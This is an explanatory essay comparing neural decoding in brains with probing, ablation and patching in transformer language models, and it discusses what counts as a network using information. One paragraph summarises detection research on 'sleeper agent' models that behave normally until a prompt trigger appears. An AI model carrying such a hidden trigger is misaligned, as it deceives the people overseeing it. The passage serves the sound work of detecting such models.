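# Decoding versus use in artificial neural networks when all the weights are known

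## The decoding problem in brains and what an artificial network lets us see

Neural decoding means working out, from recorded brain activity, what a person or animal was seeing, doing or remembering at the time. Neuroscientists do it with electrodes, EEG and fMRI scanners. In the mid-2010s machine-learning researchers borrowed the method for artificial neural networks, where it is called probing. *Probing artificial neural networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) traces it back to brain studies of the early 2000s. Information can be present in a network without anything downstream using it, but when a classifier can read a property off the activity, people in both fields are tempted to infer that the system represents that property and uses it. Unlike with a brain, anyone who has an artificial network's files can look up the strength of every connection, and that difference ought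 to matter here.

### From decoding to use

*Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) describes a simple version of the experiment. A volunteer lies in a scanner and repeatedly looks at striped gratings in one of two orientations. The scanner returns one number for each voxel, a block of tissue a few millimetres across. The researchers select N voxels in the primary visual cortex (V1), so each trial is a point in an N-dimensional space. They use part of the trials to fit a linear classifier, a flat boundary intended to separate the two orientations, and score it on the rest. They repeat this, holding back a different part each time, and average the scores. A score above chance means that the activity carries information about orientation.

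The dispute is over the next step, which Ritchie and colleagues call the decoder's dictum: if you can decode something from neural activity, you have strong evidence about what that activity represents. They define a representation as a state that carries information and plays a role in the system because of that information, so the dictum is partly a claim about use.

The retina contains all the information that the visual system can act on, but nobody thinks the retina recognises faces. Neuroscientists therefore distinguish information that is merely present from information in a format that a later neuron could read. To a first approximation, a neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, as a linear classifier does. So if a linear classifier can read a property in a single step, a neuron could too. Kriegeskorte and Kievit, whom Ritchie and colleagues quote, even defined "explicitly represented"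 as readable by a linear combination of neural activities.

Ritchie and colleagues answer that linear classifiers are "informationally greedy", meaning that they use any difference between the conditions, whether or not the brain uses it. Suppose neurons A and B both fire more for vertical stripes, but the next neuron receives input from A but not B. A classifier may well put most of its weight on B, and we couldn't tell this from its accuracy.

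Ritchie and colleagues' main example is V1, where neuroscientists know fairly well how neurons encode orientation. fMRI decoding can recover orientation from V1, but researchers don't fully understand why, since a typical voxel is too coarse to resolve the columns of cells that share a preferred orientation. The classifier may be picking up small sampling biases, large-scale biases in how V1 maps the visual field, or activity caused by the edges of the stimulus. Decoding accuracy can also be higher in an area where fewer cells encode the feature. Most cells in area V5/MT+ encode the direction of motion, and fewer than half of V1 neurons are sensitive to motion at all, yet one study they cite got 86% accuracy from V1 and 65% from V5/MT+. Nor does a failure to decode information show that it is absent. In part of the macaque's face-processing system, fMRI decoding could not recover the identity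 of a face, although recordings from single neurons in the same areas show that they encode it strongly.

Timing does not make the inference safe either. *Machine Learning for Neural Decoding* gives the example of somatosensory cortex, which may carry information about a movement before it happens simply because motor cortex has sent it a copy of the command. A link between decoding and behaviour is better evidence. In one shape-discrimination study, two visual regions both carried the shape category, but decoding succeeded on trials the subjects got right and failed on trials they got wrong only in the lateral occipital cortex. Ritchie and colleagues count this as evidence but not as sufficient evidence, because a region can carry information that correlates with whatever drives behaviour without driving the behaviour itself.

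Ritchie and colleagues compare decoding in cognitive neuroscience with brain–machine interfaces, in which engineers decode brain activity to move a cursor or a prosthetic limb. The engineers care whether the limb goes where the patient wants it. They pay little attention to whether their decoder resembles anything in the brain, and they draw no conclusions about brain function from its success. Ritchie and colleagues think decoding in cognitive neuroscience typically provides no better basis for such conclusions.

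Much of the V1 puzzle arises because each fMRI voxel combines signals from thousands of neurons. But even if an experimenter recorded every neuron perfectly, a linear classifier would still use any signal that improved its predictions, whether or not the brain used that signal.

### Six worries

The slogan that decoding does not show use covers several separate complaints. It helps to number them, because access to the weights affects each one differently.

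1. The experimenter's decoder may read what no downstream neuron reads. De Wit, Alexander and colleagues (2016), in *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?*, put this as a difference between "experimenter-as-receiver" and "cortex-as-receiver": most neuroimaging interprets signals from the standpoint of an outside observer, when the question is how, or whether, the rest of the brain uses them.
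2. Nobody knows the downstream connections. Even a connectome, a full map of which neuron connects to which, would leave out whether each connection excites or inhibits, and how strongly.
3. Recordings are partial and noisy. The experimenter sees a sample of neurons, or averages over many, for a limited number of stimuli.
4. Use may spread over many readers. If a thousand neurons each take a little of the signal, no single connection looks important.
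5. Use may be nonlinear or depend on context. Ivanova and colleagues point out that many computations in dendrites, the input branches of neurons, are nonlinear, so a real neuron may extract what a linear decoder misses. A signal may also matter only when some other signal is present.
6. Redundancy may hide use from lesions. When two pathways carry the same information, destroying one can leave behaviour intact, and the experimenter wrongly concludes that it did nothing.

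Worry 1 is that an experimenter will conclude that a system uses information it actually ignores. Spread, nonlinearity and redundancy (worries 4, 5 and 6) mostly produce the opposite mistake, where the experimenter fails to notice that the system uses the information.

### The parts of a transformer

Most work on the question in artificial networks concerns transformers, the design behind language-model assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token position it keeps a vector, a list of numbers that may be hundreds long in a small model and tens of thousands long in a large one. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a vector from a lookup table, and every layer adds to it in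 two steps. Writing h for the vector as it enters a layer:

h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

At any depth, the residual stream is the sum of the embedding and everything that earlier components have added. A component "reads" the stream by multiplying it by a matrix and "writes" to it by adding a vector. What one component writes stays in the stream unless a later one cancels it.

Attn stands for a set of attention heads, which move information between token positions. Each head multiplies the stream at the current position by a query matrix W_Q, and the stream at each position it can attend to by a key matrix W_K. The dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of the head's dimension, gives a score for each position, and a softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head also multiplies the stream at each of those positions by a value matrix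 W_V, averages the results using the weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix W_O and adds the result to the stream at the current position. W_Q and W_K determine where the head takes information from, while W_V and W_O determine what it takes and how it writes it to the stream. A direction in the stream can therefore matter to a head by changing where it attends or by forming part of what it copies.

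The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time and computes

MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

Each row of W₁ holds one neuron's read-in weights, through which it takes input from the stream. The neuron takes the dot product of that row with h, adds a bias and applies σ, a nonlinear function; the original transformer used one that sets negative numbers to zero. The matching column of W₂ is what the neuron writes to the stream. Newer models vary this design (Llama 3 has gated MLPs), but the component still begins with a linear reading of the stream. Ivanova and colleagues object that a linear probe is a poor stand-in for downstream processing because most layer-to-layer transformations are nonlinear, but in a transformer the nonlinearity comes after the linear reading.

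Before each component reads the vector, a normalisation step recentres and rescales it. Elhage and colleagues fold most of this step into the neighbouring matrices, but they cannot fold in a scaling factor, which changes from input to input. The same amount of signal along a direction may therefore reach a component more strongly in one text than in another. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the residual stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, which the model converts into probabilities for the next token.

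Elhage and colleagues calculate that an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. At layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the earlier layers therefore have 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and the later layers have as many again. All of these neurons have to communicate through the same vector, so many of them could be reading any given direction.

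### Probes, ablation and patching

A linear probe is the artificial-network version of the classifier in the scanner experiment. The researcher chooses a layer and a token position, runs labelled texts through the network and saves the vector h for each. For a yes-or-no property the probe predicts

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

and the fitting procedure adjusts w and b until p matches the labels as closely as it can. For a quantity, ordinary linear regression does the job. The researcher then scores the probe on texts it has not met. Throughout, the network's own weights stay as they were. The vector w is the probe's filter: it says how to read the property out. The direction in which activations move when the property itself changes is the pattern, and the two usually differ, since a good filter also has to cancel out whatever else varies in the same activations.

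A probe's high accuracy can mislead even about what information is present. Hewitt and Liang proposed fitting the same kind of probe to random labels and subtracting its accuracy from the accuracy on the real ones, a check described in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). If a probe gets 95% on the real task and 90% on the random one, most of its success comes from its own capacity to memorise. A probe that passes the check still shows only that the information is present. The information may be left over from earlier processing, and nothing later may use it.

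For some purposes, such as monitoring, a direction in a model's activations can be useful even if the model never uses it, because a detector only has to go off at the right time. Barez and colleagues describe work by MacDiarmid and others on "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. The researchers took pairs of prompts that asked the model whether it was doing something dangerous, one answered yes and the other no, and used the difference between the average activations as a detector. It spotted triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, though the fitting data contained neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour.

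To test for use, researchers intervene. They choose a component or direction S, replace its activity during a run on input x, let the rest of the network carry on, and compare a score M (say, the logit of the right answer) with and without the change:

effect = M(normal run) − M(run with S replaced)

If the replacement is zero or an average value, this is ablation. If it comes from a run on a different input, it is activation patching. One could run a sentence with a singular subject and a sentence with a plural one, copy a head's activity from the second run into the first, and see whether the model now prefers "are" to "is". To ablate a probe's direction, researchers subtract the part of the vector that lies along the filter:

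h_new = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

A large drop in performance suggests that the network was using something in that direction, though the removal may have damaged other information too. If performance doesn't drop, that proves little, as Barez and colleagues caution, because another copy of the information or another pathway may have preserved the behaviour. This is the same problem as worry 6, and it remains even though we can inspect every part of the network.

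### What a neuroscientist would envy

Chris Olah, one of Elhage's co-authors, set out the contrast with brains in a short essay, *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). He was struck by how much easier his job was than a neuroscientist's, and he listed six advantages:

- A researcher can record every neuron's response to as many stimuli as they like, without noise, and come back later to find the same neurons unchanged.
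- The researcher has the weights as well as the connectome.
- Many neurons share the same weights, so there are fewer distinct ones to study. Olah puts human V1 at about 150 million neurons, and early vision in InceptionV1, an image classifier, at about a thousand.
- By starting from noise and optimising an image until a neuron fires strongly, a researcher can find out what causes it to fire, and not merely what tends to accompany its firing.
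- Ablating a neuron, or setting it to a chosen value, is trivial, and researchers can edit individual weights too.
- Everyone can study the same network. Olah and his collaborators all know unit 4c:447 of InceptionV1 as a car detector.

Having the weights matters most for the question of use. In *Visualizing Weights* (2021), Voss, Cammarata and colleagues observe that a connectome shows neuroscientists only which weights are non-zero, and that neuroscientists might greatly value the access to weights that researchers already have in artificial networks. They were also surprised at how seldom anyone looked at those weights. In *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning*, a rough note from later that year, Olah again singled out access to all the weights. He argues that because researchers also know how each artificial neuron computes its output, they have in principle everything they need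 to reason their way through the network, though he adds that this is tricky.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found that the weight vector of a truthfulness probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google language model, was a poor guide to what the model used. Ablating features that the probe and the model shared flipped the output up to 27% of the time, compared with 6% for an equally large set that only the probe relied on. The probe's weights are fitted by a researcher, but the read-in weights are part of the network, and a researcher can compare the two directly.

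## What counts as using information

If a probe's filter points in the same direction as a neuron's read-in weights, the neuron takes in the same information as the probe. Whether the network uses that information depends on how strictly we define "use". People mean at least four different things by the word, and we can distinguish them by looking at a single neuron.

### One neuron, four senses

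Imagine a language model that has to continue a sentence with either "is" or "are". Along one direction in its residual stream the activation, a, is +1 when the subject is plural and −1 when it is singular, so a linear probe can read number without difficulty. A neuron in a later layer has a read-in weight of 2 along that direction and stays silent below a threshold t:

m = max(0, 2a − t)

Each unit of the neuron's activity m raises the logit of "are" relative to "is" by v. The rest of the model favours "is" by 2 logits, so

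logit("are") − logit("is") = −2 + vm

1. Reading: a component takes the information in. The neuron's weight along the direction is 2 and not 0, which is enough, whatever t and v are. If v is 0, nothing the neuron does about number reaches the output, but the neuron still reads number.
2. Potential effect: altering the information would change the output. Let v = 4 and t = 5. On ordinary sentences 2a never exceeds 2, so the neuron never fires and "are" always gets 12%. But a researcher who pushes a up to 3 makes the neuron fire, and "are" jumps to 88%.
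3. Actual effect: the information does change the output on inputs the network meets. Lower t to 1. Now "are" gets 88% after a plural subject and 12% after a singular one.
4. Useful effect: the change is for the better, so training had reason to keep the connection. With v = 4 it is. With v = −1, a plural subject lowers "are" from 12% to 5%, and the model would do better without the connection.

During training, a language model's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right word. After a plural subject, the penalty is 2.13 without the neuron, 0.13 with v = 4 and 3.05 with v = −1.

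Researchers can easily test something weaker than any of these by mistake. A linear probe tests only whether information is in a usable format, which *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes from whether the system uses it. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) makes a similar point about experiments that remove a property from a model's activations. Earlier work had tested whether the model could still be fine-tuned to use the property, instead of whether it already used it.

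### Harding's three criteria

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), the philosopher Jacqueline Harding turns conditions on representation that philosophers of cognitive science widely accept into tests for language models. Harding proposes that a set of activations represents a property when the activations carry information about the property (Information), the system uses that information to perform a task (Use), and the activations could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property (Misrepresentation). A task, in this account, is a set of inputs together with a measure of how good each output is.

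A probe tests Information. The mutual information between a property Z and the activations h is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once we have seen the activations. A probe's expected loss cannot be lower than H(Z | h), so a low loss guarantees a certain amount of information. If half the subjects are plural, H(Z) is 1 bit, and a probe with an expected loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about number.

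To test Use, the researcher alters the activation vector so that every plausible probe for number becomes less certain, while probes for all other properties predict roughly what they did before. Harding calls this an "ablate" intervention. If the model was using number, its output should get worse in an expected way. Suppose the model gives "is" 99% and "are" 1% after "the man with the children". If the intervention moves both to 50%, that is evidence that the model was using number. If "was" gets 99% instead, the output is also worse, but the verb is still singular, so the researcher has probably damaged something else.

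To test for Misrepresentation, researchers intervene in the opposite direction. Suppose BERT, an older language model from Google, wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher pushes the probes' predictions towards "noun" and tries to change nothing else. If BERT then gives a higher probability to "grammatical", this supports the suspicion. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) reviews similar experiments in which researchers intervened on a model's information about subject–verb number and its accuracy at agreement increased.

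Harding argues that we need probes even when we have all the weights, because knowing exactly what the later layers do to an activation vector tells us very little about how they handle information about a property such as number. A real model has no labelled step at which it uses number. She therefore uses probes as stand-ins for the ways the later layers might read this information. She suggests keeping to probes that are linear and no larger than necessary, though she allows exceptions to both rules.

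Harding's Use criterion requires both an actual effect and a benefit, but the researcher chooses the task used to measure the benefit. Harding leaves this choice open deliberately, because language models go through several stages of training with different objectives, and because people want to explain performance on tasks the models weren't trained for. For example, a model might use grammatical number to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, even though its training never rewarded such judgements. Using information can therefore count as beneficial under Harding's criterion even when it brings no benefit under the training objective.

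Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, objects to tying representation to a task at all. Someone with a map of Toronto can use it to get from any point in the city to any other, and we'd explain all those journeys by the same map. Likewise, if a model represents grammatical number, that should help explain its choice of both pronouns and verbs.

Harding presents her tests as ideals that experiments approximate. Nobody can fit every plausible probe or control for every other property. Redundancy (worry 6) can also make her tests, like any other ablation, miss information that the network uses.

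### The same distinctions in neuroscience

Neuroscientists have arrived at a similar list from the other direction. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, sort the evidence that a neural response r represents a feature s into four dimensions. They define three of them with information theory, where n stands for some other feature:

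sensitivity = I(s; r) / H(s)

specificity = I(s; r) / H(r)

invariance = 1 − I(n; r | s) / H(r | s)

Sensitivity is how much of the feature one can recover from the response, usually estimated by a decoder's accuracy. Specificity is how much of the variation in the response the feature explains. Invariance is high when other features make no difference to the response while the feature is held fixed.

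The number direction shows how the three measures can differ. Suppose that a also shifts slightly depending on whether the subject is a living thing, so that it takes four equally common values. Sensitivity to number is still 1, because we can still tell from a whether the subject is plural. Specificity falls to 0.5, because half of the variation in a is now unrelated to number, and invariance to whether the subject is a living thing is 0. We can calculate all three without looking at any later layers.

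The fourth dimension, functionality, concerns use and requires that later processes draw on the response. Pohl and colleagues imagine a person deciding whether to eat an apple while scientists record how the brain responds to its ripeness. If activity spilled over into a neighbouring area that plays no part in the decision, that area would carry information about ripeness and would even predict whether the person eats the apple. "Use implies causality", they write, so the best evidence comes from intervening on the response. In one experiment they cite, researchers stimulated neurons in visual area MT that prefer a particular direction of motion, and this biased reports of the perceived motion towards that direction.

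The match between the neurons' preferred direction and the reported one matters for the same reason that Harding asks for an expected kind of failure. In Baker and colleagues' example, a stroke could disrupt a frog's response to prey, while stimulating the right neurons could make the frog respond to a worm that isn't there. Both change behaviour, but only the second change fits what the neurons are supposed to represent. Baker and colleagues also informally polled visitors to their poster at a 2024 conference, asking how they thought about representation and what they claimed in print. Some thought in terms of causal effects but published claims only about usable information, and nobody reported doing the reverse.

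Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that people who study artificial networks are repeating this history and should adopt its distinctions. One of their principles separates represented information, which is everything that someone could decode, from computationally implicated information, which later computations use. Researchers can decode an object's category from much of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise what they see. Language models likewise encode linguistic properties that they don't need for their training task.

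Showing that a component affects behaviour does not establish what role it plays. When researchers briefly silence one song region in a zebra finch, its singing breaks down at once, but after permanent damage to the same region the song recovers. The sudden silencing had disrupted circuits downstream, so the breakdown was poor evidence of what the region itself does. Suppose that, in the example above, removing the neuron makes "are" less likely. The neuron might be signalling a plural subject, or any plural noun near the verb. Hu and colleagues recommend stating the proposed role first and then finding a case where the possible roles would produce different results. One such case is "The man with the children", where the subject is singular but the noun nearest the verb is plural.

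Neither Pohl and colleagues' functionality nor Hu and colleagues' computational implication requires the effect to be helpful, so the neuron with v = −1 could meet both criteria.

### Do the weights settle it?

Someone with the model's files can look up the read-in weight of 2 and confirm that the neuron reads the direction, but showing that the direction carries grammatical number takes labelled sentences. Reading is also an easy criterion to meet. In a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/64 in size and almost never exactly zero, so nearly every neuron reads nearly every direction a little.

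To show a potential effect, we need activations as well as weights. A real neuron adds up everything it reads from the stream, so whether a given change in a pushes it past its threshold depends on what else is in the stream, which varies from sentence to sentence. Using the weights alone, we might prove that number would matter at some activation vector, but perhaps no text ever produces that vector. The weights can be more useful for ruling an effect out, as they are here when v is 0.

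Whether information actually affects the output depends on the inputs. The neuron with t = 5 does nothing because a stays between −1 and 1. If people began sending the model texts on which a reached 3, number would start to affect the output through this neuron, without any change to the weights.

Whether the effect is useful also depends on which answers are correct, and the files don't specify that "are" is correct after a plural subject. To determine that, we need the training objective, and there may be more than one. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes the usual sequence, in which a model first learns to continue text and may then be fine-tuned, often using a second network that scores its answers. A connection could help with the first objective and hurt with the second. We also can't assume that a connection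 is useful because it survived training. A neuron's effect on "are" may be harmful while the same neuron does more good elsewhere, and training may have found no easy way to separate the two.

Knowing the weights is still a great advantage. It lets a researcher remove a connection, run the model again and compare the penalties, but this test also requires a sample of texts and the objective. Baker and colleagues make the general point that full access to a network "does not trivialize the problem" of analysing its representations.

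### Effect or function

An engineer may reply that usefulness doesn't matter. To predict how the model will handle the next sentence, or to change what it does, we need to know what affects its output. The neuron with v = −1 lowers the probability of "are" by seven percentage points whether or not it was useful during training, so a prediction that leaves it out will be wrong.

That seems right to concede for prediction and control, but it works less well as an account of representation. Yetman quotes the philosopher William Ramsey's complaint that if every causal step between input and output counts as a representation, the representational theory of mind becomes the "causally relevant to the processing theory of mind", which Ramsey thought vacuous.

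The main alternative is teleosemantics, a family of theories that tie what a state represents to what it is for. *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing* explains this through proper functions. A device's proper function is an effect it was selected for, whether by evolution, reinforcement learning or deliberate design. Pumping blood is a proper function of hearts because it helped the genes behind them to spread. Hearts also thump, but that isn't what they are for. Similarly, the number direction isn't for making "are" less likely after plural subjects, even if it has that effect through one neuron.

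The best argument for bringing in function is that we need it to make sense of mistakes. Suppose that after "the man with the children" the activation a is +1, because "children" is the nearest noun, and the model predicts "are". If we looked only at causes, we could say that the direction tracks plural nouns near the verb and that it did so correctly. To call this an error, we need to say what the direction is supposed to track, and the training objective, which rewards "is" here, gives us a candidate. Baker and colleagues give a similar example from vision, in which people sometimes see faces in electrical outlets. If a brain area responds to both faces and outlets, then unless we give it some task, such as recognising other people, we could just as well say that it represents "faces or outlets" and is never wrong.

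Function isn't always enough to determine what something represents. Neuroscientists have known for decades that a region of the frog's brain responds to small dark moving spots and drives the frog's strike at prey, but they still disagree about whether it represents food or small moving objects.

Yetman takes a position between the two. He requires a state to play a causal role in robust behaviour, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in circumstances, but he doesn't require the behaviour to succeed. Someone who reads a map of Toronto with the compass reversed will reliably get lost, but still has a map of Toronto. Similarly, a model that reliably made "are" less likely after plural subjects could still represent number while using it badly. This seems right for the number direction, which other neurons may be using correctly. But the map example may be persuasive partly because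 the mapmaker meant the map to match the city, regardless of who uses it.

If function comes from history, two identical networks can differ in whether their states have functions. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) discusses a being with the same internal causal organisation as ours but no history of evolution or successful use. We can similarly imagine two identical network files, one produced by training and the other by a random number generator. On a strictly historical view, only the trained network's states have functions, though no experiment on the two files could tell them apart. The philosopher Nicholas Shea loosens the requirement by accepting learning from feedback as a source of function, which covers the trained network but not the randomly generated one. We don't have to settle this to find out whether a connection is useful in the fourth sense. We can test whether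 removing it would raise the training penalty, and the result will be the same for both files.

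## Evidence from brains: inferred readouts and wiring diagrams

Neuroscientists can estimate what one brain area reads from another without knowing the connections between them. They record from both areas at once and find which changes in the first area's activity correlate with changes in the second's. For a few small nervous systems, they can also map the wiring.

### Estimating what V2 reads from V1

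V2, the second visual area, is the main target of V1's output. Semedo's thesis, *Inter-area communication in the brain* (2018), analysed recordings from both areas in three anaesthetised macaques. He and his colleagues published its main result in 2019. Electrodes picked up 88 to 159 neurons in the output layers of V1 and 24 to 37 in the layers of V2 that receive V1's signals. A screen showed striped gratings at eight orientations, 400 times each. Semedo counted each neuron's spikes in 100-millisecond windows and subtracted the neuron's average response to the grating shown. This left only the fluctuations from one showing to the next, so the two areas couldn't appear related just because both respond to gratings.

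He then predicted V2's fluctuations from V1's with a linear regression:

Y = XB

X has a row for each time window and a column for each V1 neuron, Y is the same for V2, and each column of B holds the weights that best predict one V2 neuron. In ordinary regression every V2 neuron gets its own independent weights. Reduced-rank regression, which *Reduced rank regression for neural communication* (2025) describes as the most popular method for this purpose, requires all of the columns of B to be mixtures of the same m sets of weights. The researcher fits the ordinary solution B_OLS, finds the m patterns that account for most of the variation in the predicted V2 activity, puts them in the columns of a matrix V, and discards the rest:

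B_RRR = B_OLS V Vᵀ

The columns of B_OLS V are the "predictive dimensions", the combinations of V1 activity that the predictions depend on. If a small number m of these dimensions predicts V2 about as well as the full regression, then V2 follows only a few patterns of V1 activity, which together make up a "communication subspace". Suppose two V1 neurons have activities x₁ and x₂, and one V2 neuron follows x₁ + x₂ while another follows 2(x₁ + x₂). The single dimension x₁ + x₂ predicts both V2 neurons. If x₁ rises by 1 and x₂ falls by 1, neither V2 neuron changes. Semedo calls a direction like this "private" to V1.

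For comparison, Semedo set aside some V1 neurons that matched the V2 neurons in number and firing rate. The remaining V1 neurons predicted both groups about equally well, explaining 15% of the variation in V2 and 13% in the held-out V1 neurons. But predicting V2 took only 2.2 dimensions on average, compared with 3.5 for the held-out V1 neurons. By a separate measure, V2's activity had more dimensions than that of the held-out V1 neurons (5.0 compared with 3.7), so the difference wasn't due to simpler activity in V2.

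The largest shared fluctuations in V1 were also not the ones that best predicted activity in V2. The most prominent activity in one area is therefore not necessarily the activity most closely related to what happens in another.

V2 surely does something nonlinear with its input, and Semedo found signs of this. When he used the subspace from one grating to predict responses to a grating at right angles, the predictions were only about 75% as good as with the second grating's own subspace. After subtracting everything the linear model could predict, he also found some remaining dependence between the areas, but it lay within the subspace he had already found.

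### What the regression cannot establish

The regression finds activity in V1 that goes with activity in V2, and the two can go together without V1 sending V2 anything. Suppose that arousal, z, affects a neuron in each area, and each neuron also has independent noise of its own:

x = z + e₁

y = z + e₂

If z, e₁ and e₂ all have a variance of 1, regressing y on x gives a weight of 0.5 and explains a quarter of y's variance, even though the true weight from x to y is zero.

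Something similar seems to happen in awake mice. In *Dissecting the contribution of corticocortical projections to shared cortical variability*, Oude Lohuis (2026) labelled the V1 neurons that project to a higher visual area called PM, and the PM neurons that project back. The labelled neurons predicted activity in their target area better than their unlabelled neighbours did, so direct connections account for part of the relationship between the areas. But most of the shared variability reflected the animal's behaviour. When Oude Lohuis removed the variability related to behaviour, predictions got worse overall and the advantage of the labelled neurons became clearer.

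Semedo's monkeys were under anaesthesia, so running can't explain his result, though some other brain-wide fluctuation might contribute. When the V1 and V2 neurons covered different parts of the visual field, one dimension was usually enough, and it coincided with V1's largest shared fluctuation, as we'd expect if a broad fluctuation were affecting both areas. Neurons that covered the same part of the visual field showed a different pattern, which makes a broad fluctuation less plausible as the whole explanation.

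The direction of influence is also uncertain, because V2 sends signals back to V1. Semedo found that V1 activity tended to precede V2 activity soon after a grating appeared, and tended to follow it later. *Decomposing the modulation of interactions between neuronal populations* uses the same regression on activity recorded at the same moment, but calls the result an "additive interaction subspace" and avoids the word "communication".

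The regression also can't show that V2 ignores a direction. The V2 neurons that read it may not be among the 24 to 37 in the recording, or the direction may vary too little for its effect to show up. With 100 showings of each grating instead of 400, Semedo found only one predictive dimension on average for either target. He therefore presents his numbers as a comparison between V2 and V1, not as a count of the dimensions V2 uses. Missing neurons can also greatly reduce how much of the target's activity can be predicted. In a simulation with no noise in the target area and purely linear connections, 100 recorded neurons out of 5,000 predicted only 11% of that activity.

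### Activity that cancels before it reaches the muscles

When a monkey knows where it will have to reach but must wait for a signal, activity in its motor cortex depends on the coming movement. The motor cortex projects to the spinal cord, yet the arm stays still. According to Lebedev's commentary *Cortical activity in the null space* (2017), the standard explanation was that activity during the wait is a weaker version of the activity during movement and stays below some threshold.

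Lebedev was commenting on *Cortical activity in the null space* (Kaufman, Churchland and colleagues, 2014), which proposed that preparatory activity cancels out. If a muscle's drive is n₁ + n₂, the sum of two neurons' firing rates, it doesn't change when one neuron fires ten more spikes a second and the other ten fewer. Directions of change in neural activity that leave the drive unchanged are called "output-null", because they lie in the null space of the readout, and directions that change the drive are called "output-potent". Kaufman and colleagues estimated the output-potent directions from the relationship between cortical and muscle activity during movement, and found that preparatory activity mostly avoided them. They also found evidence of similar cancelling between premotor and primary motor cortex.

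This explanation depends on the same readout applying during preparation and movement. Lebedev thought the model appeared to contradict some earlier findings. Darlington and Lisberger (2020), in *Mechanisms that allow cortical preparatory activity without inappropriate movement*, found evidence against it for eye movements. They recorded from a region that helps monkeys follow a moving target smoothly with their eyes. Preparatory changes in its firing predicted the later movement, which they took as evidence that the activity was not confined to output-null directions. They propose that the region's output sets a gain, g, which controls how strongly the eyes respond to visual motion. In the simplest version, eye speed = g × v, where v is the motion the monkey sees. While the monkey looks at a stationary dot, v is 0, so g can change without moving the eyes. An experimenter who recorded only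 during that period would find no effect of g and might wrongly conclude that nothing reads it.

In a brain–machine interface, the readout is known because the experimenters choose its weights. In the experiment behind *Constraints on neural redundancy*, about 100 neurons in a monkey's primary motor cortex controlled a cursor. The experimenters decided which combinations of firing moved the cursor (output-potent activity) and which had no effect on it (output-null activity). The distribution of output-null activity depended on the output-potent activity at the time, so output-null activity carried information about the cursor's movement even though its weight in the readout was exactly zero.

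The brain may still have used activity that did not move the cursor. *Preparatory activity and the expansive null-space* (2024), a review, describes output-null signals that do not drive movement directly but are essential to the computation behind it. Other neurons in the motor cortex may respond to these signals even though the cursor does not.

### When the wiring is known

A wiring diagram may not show when a neuron fires. The neuron in the grammar example has activity m = max(0, 2a − t). A connectome that showed the connection and even its strength, 2, but not the threshold t, would look the same whether the neuron fired after plural subjects (t = 1) or never fired on ordinary sentences (t = 5). A single recording of m = 1 when a = 1 would show that t = 1.

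Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, developed a theory of this uncertainty for large networks whose neurons feed back on one another. In the set-up described in Beiran's talk *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, a "teacher" network stands for a nervous system with a known connectome, and the researchers train a "student" network to reproduce its activity. The student has the teacher's connectivity, but its neurons and synapses have different properties. The connectivity often did not determine the activity, even in networks that performed a specific task. According to the talk's summary on World Wide (2024), a neuroscience seminar site, recordings from a small subset of neurons could remove the ambiguity, and the theory can identify the most useful neurons to record.

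A wiring diagram is more useful when researchers also know what the circuit is for. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) built a model of the fruit fly's motion-detecting circuits with 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. They assumed that neurons of the same type share properties, which left only 734 unknown numbers: a time constant and a resting voltage for each cell type, and the strength of a single synapse for each pair of connected types. They adjusted these by training the model to detect motion in video, without recordings from flies.

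Lappalainen and colleagues trained the model 50 times and compared the ten best versions with results from 26 experimental studies. Some of the fly's visual neurons respond more to increases in light and others to decreases. The median prediction of the ten versions was correct for all 32 cell types whose preference was known. The models also correctly predicted that T4 and T5 neurons detect motion in particular directions. When the researchers kept the connectome but chose the unknown parameters at random, the models could still predict responses to light and dark, but they predicted responses to motion direction poorly.

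Even together, the connectome and the task did not fully determine how each neuron responds. In the fly, T4c neurons respond to upward motion. Some of the 50 trained models reproduced this, some had T4c responding to downward motion, and some had it responding with no preferred direction. The models with the wrong direction did less than half a percent worse on the task than those with the right one. They also had the responses of two cell types that inhibit T4c swapped. An experimenter who measured T4c's preferred direction could therefore rule out the wrong models and learn about the other two cell types.

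A path between two neurons in a connectome also doesn't guarantee that one has much influence on the other. Earlier analyses of the fly's wiring found short paths between almost any two neurons, which suggests that signals could spread across the whole brain. But *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* modelled the brain's dynamics and found that they were best described by small, largely independent groups of neurons, so stimulating one group had little effect on the others. Testing this in a real fly will require perturbing its neurons.

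### What an artificial network's files add

The fly model's missing quantities are all available for a transformer:

| Quantity | Fly visual model | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Which units connect | Mapped with electron microscopes | Given by the weight matrices |
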